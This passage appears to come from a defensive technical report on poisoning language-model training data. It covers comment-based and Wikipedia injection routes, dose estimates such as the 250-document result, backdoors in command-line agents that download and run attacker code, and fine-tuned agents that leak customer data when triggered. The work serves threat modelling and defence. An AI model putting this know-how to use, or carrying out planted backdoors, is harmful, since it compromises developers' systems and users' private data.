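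The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but complained that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw. The team replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. The reviewers have a point about novelty, but the reply matters more to a defender, because a known remedy that hardly anyone uses leaves the data about as exposed as no remedy would.

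### From a comment box to the corpus

Neither route reaches most of the text that language models learn from. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, which stores its own copies of pages, so a later buyer of the domain cannot change them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at text that outsiders can add to ordinary pages they do not own, mainly by leaving comments. This attacker does not know which pages a developer will use, and so has to work with probabilities:

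chance of inclusion = chance that the page accepts outside text × chance that the crawler captures the text × chance that it survives filtering

The second and third terms are conditional. Each applies only to text that has made it through the stage before.

For the first term, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of them.

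They estimated the second term by simulation. In their saved copies of the pages they replaced real comments with poisoned questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the standard tool that turns a web page into plain text. The tool tries to discard menus and other clutter, and might have discarded comments too, but it kept 71.9% of the planted ones. (The team also posted comments to a WordPress site on their own machines, to confirm that the text of a posted comment appears in what a crawler saves.)

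The third term comes from Dolma 3's public filters. Rules on properties such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filters passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the remainder, so about 5.5% of the pages passed all three stages. Deduplication made no difference. These filters score the page as a whole, so a short comment benefits from the quality of the article above it. That probably explains why Graf and colleagues gained little when they had a language model revise comments over several rounds to get more of them through.

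Together:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try:

250 ÷ 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Most of those attempts would end immediately, because only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages would have comments. The attacker would therefore post about 6,500 comments, which automated commenting software could easily do.

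The real number could be a good deal higher than 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, for ethical reasons, so their figures do not account for spam filters and moderators who delete comments before a crawler arrives. They also started from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so the 71.9% measures text extraction, not the chance that a crawler returns after the attacker posts. The first term also includes sites where commenters need an account. In the team's larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, only about 23% let visitors post without one. If an attacker could use only those pages, the 190,000 would rise to roughly 820,000.

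However, the average includes many pages that an attacker would know to avoid. Someone who commented only on English pages would lose far fewer comments to the language filters. Another developer's filters might be looser or stricter than Dolma 3's, the only set the team tested.

The figure of 250 needs more caution than the other numbers because the documents in that experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas 250 surviving comments would contain fewer than 10,000 words in total. Small models that Graf and colleagues trained on such comments came to favour the attacker's chosen brand, but nobody has shown that 250 comments are enough to cause this.

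### Why advertisements failed

The second term of the formula rules out advertisements as a route, even though an advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites whose owners never see the text. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on stored Common Crawl pages. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them.

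The team then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that runs scripts. Most of the ad slots now filled, but usually inside a sealed frame whose contents do not become part of the page's text. About 6% contained readable text, and a manual check found only Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code. This result applies to advertisements that outside networks place automatically, not to sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page as normal text.

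### What rewriting removes

Some developers train on web pages that a language model has rewritten in cleaner prose, a step the formula leaves out. Graf and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite at least 250 documents for each of four kinds of poison.

| Poison | What survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% of documents |
| Word-for-word repetition of an instruction after a trigger | 1.0% |
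| Harmful answers after a trigger | The answer in 70.0%, the trigger in 6.7% |
| A false or slanted claim in ordinary prose | 65.3% |

Rewriting is thus a fairly good defence against backdoors that depend on an odd string, because the rewriter removes the string. It does much less against propaganda, because a faithful paraphrase of a false claim is still false. With 65.3% of claims surviving, the attacker who needed 190,000 pages would need about 285,000. That is inconvenient but unlikely to stop the attacker, and the developer has to pay to run a model over the whole corpus. Harmful answers that lose their trigger no longer form a backdoor, but the model still trains on them.

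### Open campaigns against crawlers

Some people poison web data publicly and on principle. The best-known project, Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. They promise website owners a practically endless supply of poisoned training data, and a source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that members work for major American AI companies. These claims come from the organisers themselves. Landymore adds that it was unclear how many sites would join, or whether AI companies could easily filter the material out.

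A participating site forwards a crawler's request to the project's server, which makes up a new page of text or code, and the site returns that page as its own. Because the site's owner cooperates, the first term of the formula is 1. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the project's output and found that the other two terms are less favourable to the project.

The researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. About 68% of those checked contained at least one real error, such as an invented sports team or code with its logic reversed, and the rest were sound. The researchers then searched Common Crawl's releases for January to June 2026 and found 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's own address. An independent site running the service did not appear in the archive. The true total may be higher,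 because the researchers searched only addresses disclosed on Reddit. They could not search for the text itself because the server never repeats an error.

Public filters treated this material inconsistently. Of Poison Fountain's prose, 50.8% passed the filters of C4, an older web corpus, 13.0% passed those of FineWeb, and 0.1% passed those of DCLM. The low figures are only weakly reassuring, because FineWeb's filters evidently rejected the prose for its format rather than its errors. Only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation, which much of the prose resembles, passed them. Of Poison Fountain's code, 93.6% passed the filters that prepare training data for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. But that training data comes from repositories, so someone would first have to upload the code to one.

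Crawler tarpits, a related tool, trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. Zhang and colleagues found 495 different pages from one tarpit, Nepenthes, in the same six months of Common Crawl. They also searched a part of the finished FineWeb dataset containing more than 443 million documents and found only one Nepenthes page, from early 2025, which shows that such text can reach a released training corpus.

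SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project was inspired by research on how practical poisoning is. No one has measured Poison Fountain's effect on a model, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one. Any effect is likely to be small. Backdoors depend on a repeated pattern, but each Poison Fountain error that Zhang and colleagues confirmed occurred exactly once in their 2,000 responses. The output is closer to ordinary noise, and damaging a model with noise would take far more than 14 documents.

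Other campaigns have had visible results by a different route. Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai, which has 46,000 followers according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), often post the false claim that the American vice-president died of rabies. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-written search answers included the same claim, along with the claim that he had infected President Trump, who had also died. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes this partly to the campaign and partly to the AI combining its sources poorly. DuckDuckGo was using models that other companies had already trained, so the falsehood most likely came in through live search.

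Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes an example that, despite its title, was probably also retrieval poisoning. A journalist published a fake article that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, and leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. A day is much too short for a developer to crawl a page, filter it, train a model and release it.

### Controls at collection time

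The three terms multiply, so halving any one of them doubles the number of pages an attacker has to try. A defender can therefore focus on whichever term is easiest to lower.

| Control | Who applies it | Term it lowers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, rate limits and moderation for comments | Website or its software provider | Page accepts the text | Fewer genuine comments, and moderators' time |
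| Content hashes | Dataset maintainer and downloader | Crawler captures the text | Harmless changes to a file also fail the check |
| Random snapshot order | Site that publishes snapshots | Crawler captures the text | Changes to the copying program; weak protection for neglected pages |
| Delayed snapshots | Site that publishes snapshots | Crawler captures the text | Older data, and work for trusted editors |
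| Separate treatment of comments | Corpus builder | Capture if removed, survival if filtered | Loss of useful discussion |
| Comparison between crawls | Corpus builder | Text survives filtering | Storage, and false alarms on busy pages |
| Weighting by source | Corpus builder | Text survives filtering | Less material from small and new sites |

Hashes stop split-view poisoning completely, but they also reject pictures that have changed harmlessly. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded CC3M again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Sites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million pictures, most of them presumably harmless, to exclude a few poisoned ones. "Perceptual" hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep those pictures, but an attacker can craft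 a poisoned picture that matches. Hashes also don't protect against poison that was there from the start, such as a comment posted before the crawl.

Snapshots are easier to fix. Wikipedia's volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, roughly 90% would be safe from a single badly timed edit. This fails if the attacker keeps restoring the edit from new accounts. A more thorough fix is for the site to take the snapshot, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors have made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A day's delay hardly matters to a developer whose training run lasts for weeks. Both measures depend on somebody noticing the bad edit, which is least likely in small-language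 editions and when the error is subtle.

The most effective way to deal with comments is to remove them before filtering, which would bring the second term close to zero wherever the software recognises them. How much useful text this loses depends on what the developer wants the model to learn. Comments under a news story are a small loss, but replies are the valuable part of a programming forum, and an extraction program can have trouble telling the two apart. Graf and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which comments stay but have to pass a filter of their own. That seems the better default, since it would stop a bad comment from passing the filter because it appears with a good article. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there would protect many corpora at once, although the developers who benefit do not control those settings.

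Comparing crawls can reveal pages that have gained comments since the last visit. It would also detect a server like Poison Fountain's, whose pages change on every visit. But busy forums and news sites also change constantly, and a new page has no earlier version to compare. The result is therefore a better reason to inspect a page than to delete it.

Weighting by source means using less text from sites where anyone can post, or repeating it less often. Its main attraction is that it needs no judgement about individual pages. But it makes the trusted sites more valuable to an attacker. Most developers would put Wikipedia near the top of the list, and Carlini and colleagues showed how to poison it. A developer who gives a source extra weight should therefore check how that source handles its snapshots. For pages outside any trusted list, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim only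 if it appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the corpus would lose true facts that only one site has published.

Model developers can also block servers that have been publicly named, which takes less effort. Three of the servers whose output Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl had been named on Reddit, so a developer could have blocked those addresses. But most of the output they found, 4,353 different documents, came from two other hosts run by the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine, and no Reddit post in their data had named either one. A blocklist built from public posts only catches campaigners who advertise their addresses.

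## How little poison is enough, and whether later training removes it

An attacker who gets text into a corpus needs enough of it to change the model, and the change has to persist through later training. Researchers measure both by poisoning data themselves and training models on it. Pretraining is expensive, so these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and most experiments test only one or two payloads.

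### Two starting points from 2024

Before 2024, most researchers who poisoned language models did so through fine-tuning. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead trained models from scratch, with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poison. They then turned the models into chatbots using clean examples and clean preference data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating a private prompt after a trigger, and favouring certain products or false facts. The fourth, a trigger meant to make the model answer harmful requests, did not persist after this training. The gibberish attack also worked when only 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million, were poison.

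Hubinger and colleagues reached a more worrying result the same year in *Sleeper Agents*. According to Souly and colleagues, Hubinger's team fine-tuned backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, and the backdoors persisted through standard post-training, particularly in larger models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Zhang and colleagues object that the poison was added after pretraining and in large amounts, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would have such access. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that safety training can fail to remove an established backdoor, but it offers little evidence about whether an outsider could establish one.

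### The 250-document result

Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same amount of data, whereas developers normally give larger models more. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs more poison when the data grows with the model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

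Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents had produced a rise of more than 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents failed at every size. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but this gave it no clear protection.

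The backdoor also appeared after each model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. In Anthropic's charts of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter runs, the gibberish starts after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which is consistent with the backdoor failing in the runs that had only 100.

Gibberish is an easy payload, so the team also tried the switch from English to German. They continued training a half-trained checkpoint of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them shared a batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

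Fine-tuning followed the same pattern with smaller numbers. Through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, the team taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. Success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests was similarly insensitive to the amount of clean data. For the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, the team fitted this formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

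attack success rate ≈ (2 ÷ n)^(0.9^β)

Taking logarithms shows that the success rate stays the same as long as 0.9^β × ln(n ÷ 2) does. If n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, ln(n ÷ 2) rises from 6.2 to 10.8, a factor of about 1.7. Five more poisoned examples almost cancel this increase, because they multiply 0.9^β by 0.9⁵, which is about 0.59, or 1 ÷ 1.7. By this formula, if a defender adds 99,000 clean examples, the attacker needs about five more poisoned ones to keep the same success rate. The team warns that other formulas would fit the same data, so applying this one outside the range they tested is risky.

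The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, mattered more than the amount of clean data. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when the team cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value.

### When the count matters and when the rate does

Later work supports the idea of a threshold number of poisoned examples, but the threshold varies a lot between attacks. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, with a backdoor designed to make the model call a software tool without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up almost half of the dataset. Success became common from about 1,000. Clean data did not prevent the backdoor but helped to hide it. When there was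 at least as much clean data as poison, most backdoored models did not make the hidden call on prompts without the trigger.

Complicated triggers also raise the number of poisoned documents needed. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), a trigger was up to ten separate strings that all had to appear in the prompt. With ten strings, most runs fell short even with 10,000 training examples, so 250 is not a general threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that making a model produce gibberish with 250 documents does not prove that 250 could teach a leading model to steal data.

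Clean data can strengthen the attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, and the resulting model replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

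The team argues that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so training cannot separate their effects and tends to link the German-speaking source to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name, so training links the source to the name instead. The effect needs clean data of the same kind as the poison, and unrelated instructions weakened it. The setting is artificial, but the team found the same effect in a small image classifier and with a dataset of old bird names. A developer could therefore fine-tune a test model on a suspicious dataset alone, see nothing odd, and then create the backdoor by mixing the data into a larger set.

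The poison rate is still the right measure for an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on different rates of poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ C × (poison rate)^a

A simple calculation gives a = 2, because the error grows with the square of any small shift away from the best weights for clean data. If the shift is proportional to the poison rate, halving the rate cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. In their theory this gives an exponent below 2, so small amounts of poison do more harm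 than the simple calculation predicts. The damage still shrinks as clean data dilutes the poison, so a large corpus protects fairly well against vandalism, though poorly against backdoors.

### Clean training after the poison

Poison at a random position in a corpus usually has a lot of clean data after it. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of this clean data on Pythia models in which the switch to German worked almost every time, continuing pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about the cause. In a run that started from a late checkpoint, the decline was roughly logarithmic, with each doubling of clean training weakening the backdoor by about the same amount.

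Just after poisoning, the model in that run sometimes switched to German for phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected this but left the backdoor in place. This helps the attacker, because a tester who tries likely phrases would then have fewer near misses to notice.

Fine-tuning on clean data weakened the backdoors more. When the team put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples. They also imitated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the success rate of GPT-3.5-turbo's backdoor to below 30%, and 2,000 cut Pythia's to almost zero.

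This is encouraging, but those examples contradict the payload directly, and a developer can write them only for a payload that somebody has thought of. Ordinary safety training contains many refusals of harmful requests, which may be why the trigger for harmful answers failed in the 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues. (They suggest another possible reason, which is that their models may have been too weak to learn the behaviour at all, since the models often produced broken text after the trigger.) But hardly any training set contains examples that contradict an unusual command in response to an unusual file name.

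### Backdoors in command-line agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues, tests such a payload. The team trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, about 500,000 documents. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker could change what the program did at any time.

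The later training was clean. It consisted of fine-tuning on roughly 150,000 examples, preference training on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. This produced an agent that operates a computer by writing commands.

The team tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. On that company's machines, an employee could set off the backdoor with a normal request, and the attacker would not have to send anything.

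For each of about 1,000 test prompts, the team ran the agent 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. They also reported the share of individual tries that succeeded. The table gives both figures after all the clean training, averaged over three runs.

| Model size | Ordinary path, at least one hit in 32 tries | Ordinary path, single try | Rare string, at least one hit in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
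|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figure is relevant when an attacker expects an agent to encounter the trigger many times and needs only one success. The single-try figure better measures the danger of one request, and at 50.9% for the largest model it is still alarming. These figures are averages, and individual runs varied widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary path, the three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% in 32 tries.

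The successes were concentrated in certain prompts. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, 4.0% of single tries succeeded. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce the payload, the share with at least one success in 32 tries would have been:

1 − 0.96³² ≈ 73%

The actual share was 20%. Some requests therefore set off the backdoor fairly often while most never did, so a tester learns more by trying many different prompts than by repeating a few.

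Clean post-training did not remove this backdoor, and fine-tuning made it work more often. With the ordinary path, the largest model's 32-try rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning, then hardly changed. The pretrained model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations, so it rarely got as far as producing a command. A developer who tested only the pretrained checkpoint could easily have missed the problem. General tests would not have revealed it either, because the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks and almost never produced the payload without the trigger.

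The results at lower doses are much weaker. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the payload at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single tries. In a run with 50,000 documents, the 32-try figure was only 0.8%, so random variation probably accounts for much of both figures. With 250 documents, the rate was zero in all five runs, which covered three model sizes and both triggers.

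This does not simply contradict the 250-document result, because the documents differed in length. Those in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' runs. The fairer comparison is with the 2,500-document run, which had about 500,000 poisoned tokens. At these similar doses, Souly and colleagues reliably got gibberish, while the agent experiment only occasionally produced the command. A command is evidently harder to plant than gibberish, at least when the trigger is a rare string.

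For the more dangerous trigger, the ordinary path, the team tested the largest model with 250 documents, which had no effect, and with about 500,000, which gave 92.7%. Nobody knows where between those numbers the backdoor becomes effective.

### Demonstrating a behaviour or stating it as fact

Most earlier poisoned data demonstrated the behaviour the attacker wanted. A document might contain an invented conversation in which the user mentions the trigger and the assistant responds with the payload. Hu and colleagues compared this with documents that state the connection between trigger and payload as a fact. A maintenance note, for example, might mention in passing that a certain folder calls for a certain command. The note doesn't show anyone running the command, and it contains no conversation to imitate.

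Statements worked far better than demonstrations. For the largest model and the ordinary path, the 32-try success rate was 92.7% with statements and 3.2% with demonstrations. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%, respectively.

The team proposes that a model learns a way of responding from demonstrations, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, but learns a factual claim from statements. Post-training teaches the model to use a command line but does not correct the false claim, so the agent acts on it. This explanation is plausible but unproven. The demonstrations were also at a disadvantage because the attacker did not know the developer's conversation format and had to imitate others. A model could learn the behaviour in those formats and fail to carry it over to a new one.

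A filter that looks for suspicious conversations in web text would therefore miss the stronger form of the attack. The statements look like ordinary technical writing, and they need no strange characters if the trigger is a plausible file path.

### A preference that mostly disappeared

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many comments reach a corpus (see the previous section), also tested how such comments affect a model. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, including poison that favoured one of two competing brands, such as Citroën over Renault. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. For each test question, they compared two answers that were identical except for swapped brand names and recorded which one the model assigned a higher probability.

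Before fine-tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison preferred the attacker's brand 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model, a shift of 19 points. After fine-tuning, the shift was 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of their original shift than smaller ones. The smallest retained about 40%, and the two largest less than 15%. With only 20 test pairs for each pair of brands, it is hard to tell the remaining 2.6 points from chance.

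The results before fine-tuning support the view that the number of poisoned tokens matters. The smallest model, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, trained on about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and shifted by 18.6 points. The largest, at 0.01%, trained on about 5.2 million and shifted by 18.7 points. Even a rate of 0.001%, which for the largest model is still about 520,000 tokens or roughly 10,000 short comments, shifted it by 11.2 points.

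### Why the results diverge

Taken at face value, the agent experiment shows that poison survives post-training and is more effective in larger models, while the brand experiment shows almost the reverse. But the two set-ups differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Payload | Largest model | Poison in that model | Measure | Clean post-training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion parameters | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | Rise in perplexity | None in the main runs | Not applicable |
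| Hu and colleagues | A fixed command after a trigger | 4 billion | About 500,000 documents, 100 million tokens | At least one hit in 32 tries | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | 92.7% (path) or 10.5% (rare string) |
| Graf and colleagues | A preference for one brand | 1.3 billion | About 52 million tokens of short comments | Which of two answers is more likely | Fine-tuning only | 2.6 of 19 points |

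The payload probably explains much of the difference. A command tied to a narrow trigger affects the model's behaviour on almost none of the clean training data, so little in later training would change it. A brand preference has no trigger, so it affects the model's answers to ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on conversations changes how the model answers all of them.

The variety of the poison may also matter. Hu and colleagues generated documents on 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of brands, so at a rate of 0.1% the largest model must have been trained on each text thousands of times. A model can learn to repeat such texts without generalising from them. This could explain why the least conversational format in Graf and colleagues' study, a plain question followed by a plain claim, had no measurable effect on the largest model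 after fine-tuning. That format also stated a falsehood as fact, so stating poison as fact does not guarantee that it lasts.

Differences in measurement add to the contrast. A test that allows 32 tries makes a rare behaviour look common, while comparing two likelihoods records a preference that might never affect an actual answer. The choice of clean data could matter too. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned models with product preferences and false facts in 2024, the bias did persist through fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used a measure much like Graf and colleagues', but their poison covered 100 comparisons and their clean data came from other datasets. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time.

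Clean training can also make a backdoor much stronger if the payload earns rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) poisoned the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that the models would sometimes ask an outside tool for help. The attacker controlled the tool but had it return correct answers. After fine-tuning, the models called the tool in at most 0.2% of tests, so a developer testing at that stage would have found almost nothing. Clean reinforcement learning then rewarded the correct answers the tool supplied, which raised the call rate to between 40% and 98% on tasks like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on new ones.

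### What a threat model should assume

A threat model should estimate the number of documents and tokens an attacker could supply, rather than their share of the corpus. For a simple payload in pretraining, a few hundred documents of ordinary length is a sensible planning figure. Poisoning an agent that runs commands seems to require far more, but there are too few experiments to set a safe limit.

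In fine-tuning, the planning figure should be lower still. The coding-assistant company from the earlier example audits 400 of its vendor's 40,000 examples. If 50 poisoned ones were enough, as they were in some of the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, the chance that the audit would miss them all is:

(1 − 50 ÷ 40,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

**Model scale.** A larger model is not necessarily safer. The 250-document attack worked equally well across a twentyfold range of model sizes, and the agent backdoor became stronger as models grew. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than one with 1.5 billion. The brand experiment suggests that larger models are safer after fine-tuning, but its largest model was small and it tested only one kind of payload.

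Developers should count later training as a control only against payloads that it directly contradicts, and even then they should measure the result. It is safest to test for backdoors after each stage, because fine-tuning can bring out a backdoor that was invisible in the pretrained model, and reinforcement learning can strengthen one that was too weak to notice. The example company, which fine-tunes a base model that somebody else trained, should not assume that fine-tuning on its own clean code will remove any payload that came with the weights.

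Applying these pretraining results to the largest models means extrapolating from small ones. The largest model that any of these teams poisoned in pretraining had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion, about 85 times as many. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold for any one size of model they trained from scratch. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they base this on three model sizes, the largest seven times the smallest.

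They also leave open how poison fares in mid-training, and whether pretraining poison can plant a payload that adapts to its surroundings, such as a different subtle flaw for each program that a coding agent edits. Production models go through far more reinforcement learning than 200 short tasks, which could either gradually remove a backdoor or reinforce it. Developers of large models are in the best position to find out. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that these developers plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several doses, and check which remain at the end.

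## Poisoned fine-tuning data, feedback and borrowed models

A developer who pretrains on billions of web pages cannot know who wrote them. In post-training, the contributors usually fall into a few groups: data vendors, the product's users, the websites and tools that an agent visits while it generates training data, the people who write reinforcement learning tasks, and the publisher of the base model. It is harder for an outsider to become one of these contributors than to post a blog comment that might be scraped for pretraining. But each contributor has far more influence than a commenter, because post-training datasets are small and developers often train on them several times.

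Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, fine-tuned models on 4,000 samples for five passes. A hundred poisoned samples would make up 2.5% of such a dataset, and the model would train on each of them five times. In a web corpus, the same hundred documents would be among billions, and the model would train on most of them once or a few times. Fine-tuning also involves less training on clean data after the poisoned samples than pretraining does.

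The short list also gives the developer options it lacks with the open web. The developer can put terms in a vendor's contract, limit how much one user's feedback counts, or choose a different base model.

### Purchased and public fine-tuning sets

Here the attacker must control some of the examples in a dataset that the developer buys or downloads. A writer who works for a data vendor has that control, and so does a volunteer who contributes to a public dataset.

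Boisvert's team, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, tested this route on agents, whose training data consists of traces recording what the agent was shown at each step and what it did. The team used two benchmarks, τ-Bench and WebArena-Lite. In τ-Bench, the agent acts as a customer-service representative and uses tools to look up and change orders. Its retail version has 115 test tasks. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks in a web browser. The payload was to send private information, such as a customer's details, to the attacker's server. The trigger was a routine-looking privacy notice in a customer's record or, in the browser, a block of ordinary text about accessibility that a human visitor would not see.

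The table shows how often the payload appeared when the trigger was present. The rates are averages over three trials of the τ-Bench tasks and two trials of the WebArena-Lite tasks.

| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Poison rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-Bench | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena-Lite | 225 | 0.5% | Above zero |
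| WebArena-Lite | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The jump between 80 and 100 samples is so steep that random variation between training runs may explain part of it. The numbers are still close to those Souly and colleagues found for simpler payloads, and a single contractor could write that many samples.

The backdoor also worked in a domain that was absent from the training data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on retail traces, 5% of them poisoned, leaked data in 82.1% of airline tasks, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 1.0%. A company that buys a dataset for one narrow purpose may therefore get a backdoor that works in the rest of its product.

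Ordinary tests would not have exposed the attack. With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, the larger model completed 35.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 41.7% after clean fine-tuning and 22.6% before any fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues describe poisoned models as matching clean ones, which slightly overstates the similarity given the six-point gap, though chance could account for the difference. In practice the gap hardly matters, because a developer who has bought a poisoned dataset has no clean copy to compare it with and would notice only that the model had improved a lot.

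Triggers made of natural text worked much better than random ones. In the browser, at a 5% poison rate, a 100-token passage of ordinary prose set off the payload in 98.2% of tasks, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length. Dates can also be triggers, and an attacker who uses one never has to deliver it. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone*, an account of fine-tuning experiments with poison rates of up to 2%, describes a dataset in which code was safe for 2024 and vulnerable for 2025.

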